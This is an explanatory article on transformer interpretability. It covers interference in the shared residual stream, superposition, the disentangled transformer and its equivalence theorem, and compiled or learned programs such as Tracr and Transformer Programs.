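# The shared residual stream as a source of interference in transformers

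## How layers share one stream, and what interference is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes how likely every possible next token is. Inside the network, each token has its own vector, a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer in turn takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it, and the final vector is used to make the prediction. The outputs of early and late layers are therefore summed in the same list of numbers.

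Engineers like this design because it makes deep networks easier to train. But it makes work harder for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a network performs from its weights and internal activity, because nobody can recover the parts of a sum from the total alone. The stream is also small compared with what it carries, so signals overlap, and anything that picks out one signal, such as a later layer or a researcher's measuring tool, also picks up a little of the others.

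### One token's path

To process the last token of the text "The capital of France is", the network first looks it up in a table and fetches its embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the stream. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3 8B as an example, an open-weight model from Meta with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens.

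The vector then passes through many sublayers, alternating between two kinds. An attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It has several heads working in parallel. Each head scores the current token against the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average vectors computed from those tokens' streams. This is how information about "France" can reach the stream of "is". A feed-forward sublayer, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the values of its neurons, which typically number four times the stream's dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers.

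Whatever the sublayer F computes, the update has the same form:

x ← x + F(x)

Sublayers only add to x. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the stream at any layer as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP sublayer so far. In a 50-layer model, the final vector is a sum of 101 vectors, one embedding and 100 sublayer outputs. The network multiplies this final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

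The formula leaves out normalization, a step that rescales the vector, in most designs just before a sublayer uses it. It matters later on.

### Reading, writing and virtual weights

The description of the stream as a communication channel comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The stream itself does no processing. Sublayers "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and "write" to it by multiplying their result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

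This has a useful consequence, which takes one line of algebra. Suppose an early MLP has neuron values u and write matrix W_O, so that it adds W_O u to the stream. A later sublayer multiplies the whole stream by its read matrix W_I. Multiplication distributes over addition, so what the later sublayer receives splits into one piece per earlier writer, and the early MLP's piece is

W_I (W_O u) = (W_I W_O) u

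The product W_I W_O (read matrix times write matrix) is a table of virtual weights. It isn't stored in the model's files, but it describes the direct connection between two layers, which may be far apart. The entry for early neuron j and later neuron i is the inner product of neuron j's d write weights and neuron i's d read weights. Unless these two vectors are orthogonal, the neurons have a direct connection, whether or not it does anything useful.

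Training cannot set virtual weights one by one. In a model of width 4,096 with 16,384 neurons per MLP, there are about 268 million virtual weights between two MLPs. The two matrices that produce them contain about 134 million numbers in total, and their product has rank 4,096 at most, so changing one virtual weight also changes others. Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), call a virtual weight an interference weight when it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

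Elhage and colleagues describe the same shortage in terms of bandwidth. Each MLP has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons before that point therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, as do the neurons after it, and all signals between the two groups must pass through the stream. Elhage and colleagues expect vectors in such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret, so they prefer to study virtual weights instead of the stream itself.

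Two attention heads can easily avoid interfering with each other by writing to separate parts of the stream, since each handles only 64 or 128 dimensions. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the space to the layers in between. But a stream of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 32 separate blocks of 128, and whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer erases it by writing its negative.

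If someone rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model's behavior would not change. The individual numbers in the vector therefore have no special meaning. This makes the stream harder to study, because researchers have to look for directions in it instead.

### Features, superposition and interference

Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "this sentence is a question". Their usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has a direction in the stream and that the stream is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that works in some settings, and they list many counterexamples, including features spread over several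 interacting subspaces.

If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a stream of width d could hold at most d features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can exceed this limit. They trained a network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. When many features were active at once, the network stored only the most important ones, one per dimension. As each feature became active less often, the network stored extra features in directions that were not at right angles to each other, first as opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

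The price is interference. Let v_j be the direction of feature j, with length one, and let a_j be its activation. To read feature j, take the inner product of the stream with v_j. Stevinson and colleagues write the result as

reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature contributes its activation times its overlap with v_j. Depending on its sign, this contribution makes feature j look more or less active than it is.

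A feature can be read along a different direction from the one used to write it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates these two directions, and interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction. Suppose a two-dimensional stream stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up 0.6 of "happy", but reading it along (1, −0.75) picks up all of "cat" and none of "happy". So features need not interfere just because their writing directions are not perpendicular. If a third feature is added to the same two dimensions, however, no choice of reading directions can keep all three apart. In general, storing more features than there are dimensions always leaves some interference.

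### How large the noise is

For directions drawn at random, the overlap between two of them averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. That is about 0.016 at width 4,096 and 0.063 at width 256. Now let 50 other features be active, each at strength 1. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number:

noise ≈ √(50/d)

This gives 0.11 at width 4,096 and 0.44 at width 256, against a signal of 1. If a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, and we treat the noise as normally distributed, about 3 in a million inactive features would be wrongly counted as present at width 4,096, and about 13 in a hundred at width 256.

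Trained directions are not random, but training can reduce their largest overlap only so far. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known lower bound on the largest overlap among many unit vectors, which approaches 1/√d when the vectors greatly outnumber the dimensions. For 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0154, barely under the typical random overlap of 0.0156. Training can still affect which features overlap. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together so often that shared directions help in reading either one. The same overlap causes interference when the text is about Christmas in July.

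The noise is tolerable because few features are active at a time. Its size, √(50/d), depends on the number of active features (here 50) and the stream's width d, not on the number of features stored. A stream of width 4,096 could store a million features and still have noise of only 0.11 when 50 are active. If half of the million were active at once, the noise would be about 11, and the signal would be lost. Nonlinear functions also help. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron with a negative offset can cut small amounts of interference to zero before they travel further. Normalization does not help because, as Vompa notes, it rescales signal and interference by the same factor.

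The square root applies only if the overlaps partly cancel, which is not guaranteed. If all 50 active features overlapped with the reader in the same direction, the noise at width 4,096 would be 50 × 0.016, or about 0.78. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must grow almost as fast as k² log m for linear readings to stay accurate under even the worst choice of k active features out of m. Vompa fixes the active set in advance, draws the directions at random, and requires only a high probability of success, so a width proportional to k log m is enough. With 50 active features out of a million, a tolerated error of 0.5, no other noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width of about 7,650.

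The more lenient figure is probably the relevant one for ordinary text, but the strict one matters when someone chooses the input with bad intent. Stevinson and colleagues trained small classifiers with a narrow middle layer, then used an automated search to find tiny input changes that made them misclassify. These changes closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

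Interference appears to reduce predictive accuracy as well as legibility. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, once the network stores every feature, its error falls in inverse proportion to its width because the squared overlaps between feature vectors shrink at the same rate. Error in four families of open language models followed the same relation.

### Where the overlap comes from

"Superposition in the transformer" can refer to several different problems, and a change to the stream would cure only some of them.

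One cause of interference is that the stream carries more features than it has dimensions. This is certain for output tokens, since the directions for 128,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. It is an inference for the more abstract features in the middle layers, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. The relation that Liu and colleagues found makes the hypothesis more plausible but doesn't establish what the features are.

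Components can interfere with each other even when the stream has spare capacity, because the architecture does not reserve directions for any of them. A head in layer 3 and an MLP in layer 10 may write unrelated information along overlapping directions, and a component reading those directions in layer 20 receives the sum. Even when the two cooperate by writing the same feature, a researcher who looks only at the stream cannot tell how much each contributed. Concatenating the outputs instead of adding them would keep them separate, but the vector would grow with every layer.

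The remaining kind of overlap arises inside a single component. An MLP may represent more features than it has neurons, and a head has to fit everything it moves into its own 64 or 128 dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trace the path from features in a one-layer language model to its logits and find two stages of compression, first in the MLP's output and then, more densely, in the residual stream. Widening or dividing the stream would affect only the second stage. The overlap among the MLP's neurons doesn't depend on the stream, so it could make a model hard to interpret even if the stream had no interference.

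### An additive stream in a nonlinear model

John Hewitt's short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream is not linear in any helpful sense. The algebra of virtual weights can leave the impression that a transformer is mostly linear, and Elhage and colleagues encouraged this somewhat by writing of the stream's "deeply linear structure". Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the stream after layer 10 of a 50-layer model. Layers 11 to 50 all receive a changed input, and their outputs change in ways that depend on the nonlinear function in each MLP, on normalization and on what attention fetches from other tokens. The final vector is therefore not simply the old one plus v, or plus some simple function of v. The stream is still a sum of sublayer outputs, but most of the terms are now different. Hewitt adds that a network without any residual connections is linear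 in the same empty sense, because its state is also a weighted sum of layer outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on all the earlier ones.

He also rejects the terms "linear read" and "linear write", arguing that starting with a matrix multiplication does not make a function linear. That seems right about the sublayer as a whole. The objection applies less to virtual weights, which are meant to describe only the direct path from a writer to a reader. Normalization complicates even that path. The standard answer, which Barez and colleagues repeat, is that for any one input normalization amounts to a fixed linear adjustment and a rescaling, so most of it can be absorbed into the neighboring matrices. The rescaling factor changes from input to input, so a virtual weight is exact only up to that factor.

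The interference formula has a similar limit. It gives the error in one reading at one point, but later sublayers may filter that error out or amplify it. Overlap is easy to compute from directions, but to learn whether it harms the model or misleads researchers, they have to remove a connection or change the architecture and measure the result. How much of the difficulty of reading a transformer comes from the shared stream, and can another design reduce it without making the model worse at prediction?

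## The disentangled transformer: concatenating outputs to make proofs tractable

It is hard to prove anything about what a transformer learns when all its layers write into the same few dimensions, so many theorists study a variant that appends each attention head's output to the token's vector as new dimensions instead of adding it to existing ones. Friedman and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, in trained models that kept a separate channel for each variable. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, gave it the form that most later proofs use, the disentangled transformer. They also proved that it is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer. Later papers often cite this theorem to show that the change loses no generality, which is true only if the ordinary transformer is allowed to be very wide.

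### The model

Nichani and colleagues leave out MLPs and normalization and keep only attention. If there are S possible tokens and T positions, each token enters as a vector of S + T numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking the token and a 1 marking its position. No embedding matrix compresses this input.

An ordinary head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, and it scores token j for token i by computing h_iᵀQKᵀh_j, where h_i and h_j are the two tokens' vectors. Only the product of the two matrices matters, so the disentangled head has a single matrix in their place. It turns the scores into weights w_ij with softmax, averages the tokens' entire vectors, and appends the average:

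h_i ← [h_i, Σ_j w_ij h_j]

The disentangled head copies this average in full, and later matrices select the relevant parts. An ordinary head would instead multiply the average by a value matrix V before adding it to the stream.

Induction heads show why concatenation helps with proofs. An induction head is a pair of attention heads that predicts the next token by finding earlier occurrences of the current token and looking at what followed them. In the disentangled model, the first head attends to the previous token and appends it to the current position as a separate block. The second head compares the current token with that block at all earlier positions and averages the tokens where the two match. The output matrix then predicts the next token from the token part of this average. This computation needs three blocks of weights. When Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models with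 10 tokens and 20 positions on tasks of this kind, those three blocks grew and all the other weights stayed small. A theorist can therefore set the other weights to zero and work out the gradient by hand.

### Concatenation is addition with enough room

Concatenating two vectors gives the same result as padding them with zeros and adding them:

[a, b] = [a, 0] + [0, b]

For example, (1, 2) and (3, 4) can be padded to (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4), which add up to (1, 2, 3, 4), and both original vectors can still be read off the sum. Adding them in two dimensions gives (4, 6), which could have come from many other pairs. The information is lost because there are too few dimensions, not because of addition itself.

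An ordinary transformer can imitate a disentangled one if its residual stream is wide enough for every head to write into dimensions that nothing else uses. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes the disentangled stream as equivalent to a very large ordinary stream in which all activations become almost orthogonal.

### The equivalence theorem

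By the theorem, any attention-only transformer, whatever its width d, has a disentangled counterpart with the same number of layers and heads and identical outputs. Conversely, any disentangled transformer has an ordinary counterpart, but that counterpart needs a width equal to the full size of the concatenated vector after the last layer. Nichani and colleagues prove the converse by padding with zeros.

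For the first half they construct a matrix Z that translates between the two models. Let h be the ordinary stream and h̃ the disentangled one, with one row per token. Then

h = h̃Zᵀ

At the input, Z is [E, P], the token embeddings and position embeddings side by side. A layer whose heads have value matrices V₁ to V_m extends it:

Z ← [Z, V₁Z, …, V_mZ]

Each column of Z is the direction that represents one coordinate of the disentangled stream in the ordinary stream. If Z has more than d columns, they cannot all be perpendicular. Multiplying the disentangled stream by Zᵀ performs all the additions that the disentangled model replaces with concatenation.

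Now take a head in the ordinary model and write A for its query-key matrix QKᵀ. For a single token the translation reads h_i = Zh̃_i, so the head's score is

h_iᵀ A h_j = (Zh̃_i)ᵀ A (Zh̃_j) = h̃_iᵀ (ZᵀAZ) h̃_j

A disentangled head with the matrix ZᵀAZ computes the same scores, and therefore the same attention weights. (One line of the published proof has V where it should have K, but the worked example after it is correct.) The entry of ZᵀAZ for coordinates a and b is z_aᵀAz_b, where z_a and z_b are columns of Z, so the overlaps between directions are now in the weights rather than in the stream.

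Suppose a stream of width 2 stores four tokens along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a head with A equal to the identity looks for earlier copies of the current token. Its rewritten matrix ZᵀAZ is:

| Current token | cat | dog | sun | sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| sun | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sea | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The 1s are the matches the head is looking for, and the −1s are interference. When the current token is "cat", the head gives "sun" less attention than "dog", although both are equally wrong. A disentangled model could simply use the 4 × 4 identity matrix, which has no such entries. But the identity has rank 4, while ZᵀAZ has rank 2 at most because everything in it passes through two dimensions. No choice of embeddings and A at width 2 can produce the identity. (Softmax ignores a constant added to all of one token's scores,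 but this saves only one dimension.)

At width d, the rank of ZᵀAZ is at most d. The same Z also appears in every head's matrices, so the heads cannot vary independently. Training the disentangled model's matrices freely removes both restrictions and therefore the interference. A narrow stream cannot implement most of the matrices that training can then reach.

The loss is sometimes small. If A is multiplied by a large number, the head in the example attends almost only to exact matches, since each direction overlaps with itself more than with any other. Several of the proofs let weights grow without limit, so softmax removes much of the interference. Softmax helps less when a head has to weigh partial matches against each other. Real heads also have a stricter limit. Their queries and keys have only 64 or 128 dimensions, so the rank of ZᵀAZ cannot exceed that, however wide the stream is.

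### How fast the vector grows

Each disentangled head copies the entire vector, including everything that heads in earlier layers appended. A layer with H heads therefore makes the vector 1 + H times as long, so one head per layer doubles it each time. Nichani and colleagues' small model starts with 30 dimensions and has 120 after two layers of one head each. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its vector would grow by a factor of 13¹², or about 23 trillion. Its input would have 51,281 dimensions (50,257 for tokens and 1,024 for positions), and its final vector would have about 10¹⁸.

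The numbers are this large because the model keeps a separate block for every path through the network. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) expands an ordinary, additive stream after two heads into eight terms, four for tokens and four for positions. The heads that write each term rotate it into its own subspace. The eight terms exist at any width, but their subspaces can stay separate only if the stream has enough dimensions.

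A more economical design would give each sublayer one channel for its own output. In GPT-2 small, the embedding takes 768 dimensions, each head's output takes 64, and each MLP's output takes 768:

768 + 12 × (12 × 64 + 768) = 19,200

That is 25 times the actual width of 768, which is conceivable but would require many more weights. The last MLP's read matrix alone would grow from 2.4 million weights to about 57 million, in a model that currently has about 124 million altogether.

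This version separates the writers, but features can still overlap within each writer's channel. Even the full disentangled model mixes some information. If a head attends equally to "cat" at position 3 and "dog" at position 7, the average it appends contains both tokens and both positions but doesn't show which token was at which position.

### What theorists have proved with it

Much of the work concerns how induction heads form. In Nichani and colleagues' task, every token depends on one earlier "parent" position, and the network has to learn which. They prove that gradient descent stores the graph of these dependencies in the first attention layer. The gradient on each first-layer weight reflects how much information one position carries about another. A token's parent always carries the most information about it, so the weight linking the two grows fastest. For the proof, they train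 only two blocks of weights, one after the other, and fix a third block, in the output matrix, at the identity and all remaining weights at zero.

Muşat and colleagues do not use this staging. Their two-layer model has 28D² weights, where D is the size of an item's vector. They prove that the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training if they all start at zero, each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and the data look the same after any rotation. In their experiments, only three of the 19 directions mattered, and these three make up an induction head. When training can change only those three, the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

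Other proofs deal with n-grams, in which the next token depends on the n − 1 tokens before it. Networks learning such data often stall for a long time at solutions that use a shorter context. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus by showing that the gradient at these partial solutions vanishes as the sequences and the weights become infinitely large. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, look at finite weights instead. They construct a two-layer model that compares the last k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens and, in the simplest case, gives each stretch the weight

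exp(β × number of matching tokens)

Only exact matches count when β is large, but partial matches also contribute when it is moderate, which helps if exact ones are rare. Comparing partial matches is graded, so it depends more on clean scores than all-or-nothing matching does.

Some of the constructions have three layers. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) builds a model that infers from the text how many steps back each token's parent is, then copies from that distance. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) lets several distances contribute at once. Its model estimates how much each distance matters by performing one step of mirror descent, and it stores the evidence for each distance in a dimension reserved for it.

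*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a disentangled transformer with L layers can perfectly identify which nodes of a graph are connected if no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart. With non-negative weights, it fails on some graphs that exceed this distance. The 3 arises because attention multiplies three copies of the current vector (as query, key and value), so each layer can triple the distance that information has traveled. For a graph of n nodes, the vector has 2^(L+1) × n dimensions after the last layer.

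Some attention heads always attend a fixed number of positions back, which shows up as a diagonal stripe in a plot of their attention. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the queries or keys of such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are nearly the same for every token. The stripe therefore comes almost entirely from rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Cheng and colleagues then proved that stripes emerge in a two-layer disentangled model under conditions based on these measurements. Interference between token features probably matters little for these heads, since their scores hardly depend on which tokens are present.

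### Whether the simplification costs anything

Several of these papers claim that nothing is lost by using the disentangled model. Cheng and colleagues write that using it "entails no loss of generality", and Varre and colleagues that it has "the same representational power" as the standard model. Both cite Nichani and colleagues' theorem. They are right if width is unlimited, because for a given number of layers and heads, the disentangled model can compute exactly the functions that an attention-only transformer of some width can compute. At a fixed width below the concatenated size, the theorem guarantees only that the disentangled model can compute everything the ordinary one can, not the reverse. The theorem also doesn't cover training. Gradient descent may find different solutions in the two models, because training the entries of ZᵀAZ directly is different from training Z and A.

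The theorem also leaves out MLPs and normalization, and most of the proofs add restrictions of their own. Varre and colleagues assume that all token embeddings are perpendicular, which requires a stream at least as wide as the vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues fix many blocks of the weight matrices at zero. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) assumes that attention scores contain a part for content and a part for position, with no cross-terms. In an ordinary first layer, ZᵀAZ has four blocks:

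EᵀAE, EᵀAP, PᵀAE and PᵀAP

The second and third terms are the cross-terms. They vanish only if A and the embeddings happen to keep tokens and positions separate, so the assumption removes one kind of interference before the proof begins.

Many of the papers include experiments on standard transformers, but these test the effect of crowding only if the model's stream is narrower than the concatenated vector. In D'Angelo and colleagues' n-gram experiments, the stream was wider. Their standard transformer had a width of 64, and the full concatenated vector for their task has only 30 dimensions. The model had an additive stream, normalization and an MLP, and it learned the same two-stage mechanism as the disentangled one. The experiment shows that addition does no harm when the stream has many more dimensions than the concatenated vector.

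In a harder test, Nichani and colleagues trained a standard transformer of width 30, with MLPs, on a task for which the concatenated vector has 120 dimensions. The induction-head solution uses 50 of these: 20 for positions and 10 each for the current token, its parent and the second head's output. A 30-dimensional stream cannot keep all 50 separate unless the MLPs free some dimensions along the way. The first layer's average attention was still close to the hidden graph. This is encouraging, though the comparison is visual and covers only one layer.

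Muşat and colleagues also trained a standard attention-only transformer, with 32 tokens and 32 positions, and found the induction head by multiplying out its weights in the same way as ZᵀAZ. The expected diagonals stood out against some noise, which they attributed to randomness in initialization and training. Overlap between embeddings would appear in the same place, so some of the noise may be interference.

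Ye and colleagues' standard two-layer model was reliable up to the predicted distance of nine steps. Their theory's recommendation to train only on graphs within this limit also worked for the standard model, which then learned a method that worked on new kinds of graphs. Training on all graphs had taught it a shortcut based on how many neighbors each node has. They define the standard model with a residual stream wider than the number of nodes, so every node can have its own direction.

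Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work in the opposite direction. They take small, trained standard transformers, with MLPs and widths such as 16, 64 or 256, and expand each into one variable per path. This gives a program in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a fixed linear step can replace normalization. (Turner, Wu and Batson expand a one-layer language model in a similar way.) Huang and colleagues then delete every part of the program that has little effect on the output, and count the result as a success if its output matches the original model's on at least 90% of inputs.

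The full program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. Nearly all the paths through that model's stream were therefore irrelevant to its answers, as was any interference they carried. Among tasks where models could handle inputs longer than those they had trained on, the method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on every task where they could not, and Huang and colleagues suggest that those models rely on more entangled mechanisms. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, though parts of one might.

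## Tracr and Transformer Programs: one channel for each variable

The disentangled transformer gives every path through the network its own block of dimensions. In 2023 two groups built working transformers with a more compact layout, one block for each variable in a program. Tracr, from Google DeepMind, converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Transformer Programs, from Princeton, learn from data, and a script then converts the trained network into Python code. Both build on the language RASP, and Huang and colleagues used a later version of it to describe their trained models.

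### Counting in RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language in which each operation corresponds to part of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. Every program starts with two variables, the tokens and their positions. Element-wise operations compute a new variable from existing ones at the same position, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, a program must use the select and aggregate operations, which together correspond to an attention head.

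Suppose a program should report, at each position of the text "xacx", what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first computes an element-wise variable, is_x, with the values 1, 0, 0, 1. Select then compares two variables for every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Here the condition is that the other position comes no later than the current one. Aggregate averages is_x over the marked positions in each row:

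| Current token | x | a | c | x | Average of is_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Another operation, selector_width, counts the marks in each row. If select marks equal tokens, the text "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. An attention head cannot count directly, because its weights always sum to one. Tracr therefore makes the head also attend to a special token at the start of the text. If w ordinary tokens match, the start token gets a weight of 1/(1 + w), and an MLP converts this back into w. For the letter "l" in "hello", the weight is 1/3, and the MLP computes 3 − 1 = 2.

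A RASP program can have any number of variables, and they never interfere with each other. Weiss and colleagues' compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs, but not how its variables would fit into a residual stream of limited width.

### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) filled this gap with a compiler that produces actual weights. The compiler first draws a graph of which variables depend on which, and lists the values each can take. Next it uses a library of hand-made parts to build an MLP or an attention head for every operation, and assigns each one to a layer. Finally it lays out the residual stream and fills in the weight matrices.

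Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others and reserved from the first layer to the last. A categorical variable with k possible values gets k dimensions and is stored as a one-hot code, with a 1 in one dimension and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable is stored as a number in a single dimension. The sublayers still add their outputs to the stream, as in any transformer, but each adds only to dimensions that nothing else writes to. The result is a standard transformer, except that it lacks normalization and its variables don't interfere with one another.

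The counting program above compiles to a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (tokens, positions and a constant 1), one holds is_x, and one holds the fraction that the program outputs. An MLP writes is_x, and the attention sublayer after it writes the fraction. The compiler labels each dimension with the variable or value it represents.

This layout wastes dimensions. A variable that the program uses once keeps its dimensions throughout the network, whereas Lindner and colleagues expect real models to reuse dimensions. Conditions that involve two variables also take many dimensions, because the compiler does not accept them directly and the programmer has to define a combined variable with a separate value for every pair of values. If the two variables have ten values each, the combined variable adds another 100 dimensions.

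### Squeezing the channels together

Because Tracr's variables start out separate, Lindner and colleagues could force them into a narrower stream and observe what happened to each one. They used a single matrix W with D rows, one for each original dimension, and d columns, one for each dimension of the narrow stream. Row i is the direction that now represents original dimension i. A sublayer's output passes through W on its way into the stream, and the transpose of W restores it to D dimensions when another sublayer reads it. If the sublayers so far have written a vector y, the next one receives

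y (W Wᵀ)

The entries of W Wᵀ are the overlaps between the directions. Like ZᵀAZ for the disentangled transformer, W Wᵀ has rank at most d, so when d is smaller than D, some variables must overlap or disappear.

Lindner and colleagues froze all the compiled weights and trained only W, for 300,000 steps. The loss gave equal weight to the error in the final answer and the squared difference between the compressed and original models' outputs at each layer. The second term was meant to keep the compressed model computing its answer the same way as the original.

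The counting model could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 and still solve its task essentially as well. Below 6, its performance got worse. Lindner and colleagues looked at the directions in a version with 8 dimensions. The token "x", the variable is_x and the answer, all of which the program needs, mostly had their own dimensions. The tokens "a", "b" and "c" were no longer represented, since the program only has to know whether a token is "x". The positions overlapped, which does limited harm because each token has only one position. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, did not separate useful variables from useless ones in this way.

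The token "x" and the variable is_x also shared part of their space. Like "Christmas" and "December" in Vompa's example, they carry nearly the same information, although is_x is empty until the first MLP writes to it.

Dropping three unused letters accounts for only three of the eight dimensions saved, so much of the remaining saving presumably came from overlap. A less restrictive method might need fewer than six dimensions. W had to be the same in every layer, so no variable could reuse the dimensions of another that the program no longer needed. Every variable also had to be read along the direction used to write it, which ruled out choosing a different reading direction to avoid interference from another variable.

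The second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts the smaller numbers in the list to find the target position, then moves the number there. After compression, the model was still almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the two models store the target position. The compiled model uses a one-hot code, with one dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model apparently uses a number along a single dimension.

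Training in the narrow stream therefore produced a different encoding of this variable, not just a noisier one, even though all the other weights were frozen and the loss penalized any departure from the original. A researcher who relied on the compiler's labels would look for an encoding that is no longer there, and the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake. Ordinary training has no frozen weights and no such penalty, so it has more room to produce unexpected encodings. However, this evidence comes from two tiny programs with hand-made weights, and Lindner and colleagues caution that results from compiled models may not carry over to real ones.

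### Learning the program from data

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, kept Tracr's layout but let training find the program. In their basic design every variable has k possible values and occupies its own block of k dimensions. An attention head has three gates, which select the variables it uses as query, key and value. If the stream holds variables x₁ to x_m, a gate with settings π₁ to π_m reads

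π₁x₁ + π₂x₂ + … + π_m x_m

In a finished program, one of the gate's settings is 1 and the others are 0, so the gate reads exactly one variable. The head has a table that pairs each query value with one key value. The head attends to the nearest token whose key matches, or to the first token in the text if none does. It then copies that token's value variable into a new block.

The stream starts with two variables, token and position, and each head adds one. With L layers of H heads, the final width is therefore

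(2 + L × H) × k

The smallest model in the paper has two layers with one head each and k = 10, which gives 40 dimensions. Each head adds only k dimensions because it copies one variable. In the disentangled transformer, each head copies the whole stream, so the width multiplies from layer to layer.

One-hot codes still need many dimensions for language. With GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 50,257 tokens, the formula gives about 7.3 million. For their language tasks, Friedman and colleagues instead described each word with several smaller variables. Four variables of 32 values take up 128 dimensions and allow about a million combinations, far more than the 10,000 words in their vocabulary.

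Gradient descent cannot train a gate that is either 0 or 1, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the choice. Friedman and colleagues therefore used Gumbel-softmax, which gives each option a score, adds random noise to the scores and converts them into proportions with a softmax. Lowering the softmax's temperature concentrates the proportions on one option. During training the temperature falls from 3.0, where a gate reads a mixture of variables, to 0.01, where it reads almost exactly one. After training, the highest-scoring option becomes the permanent choice. A script then writes each head as a series of "if" statements and each MLP as a lookup table.

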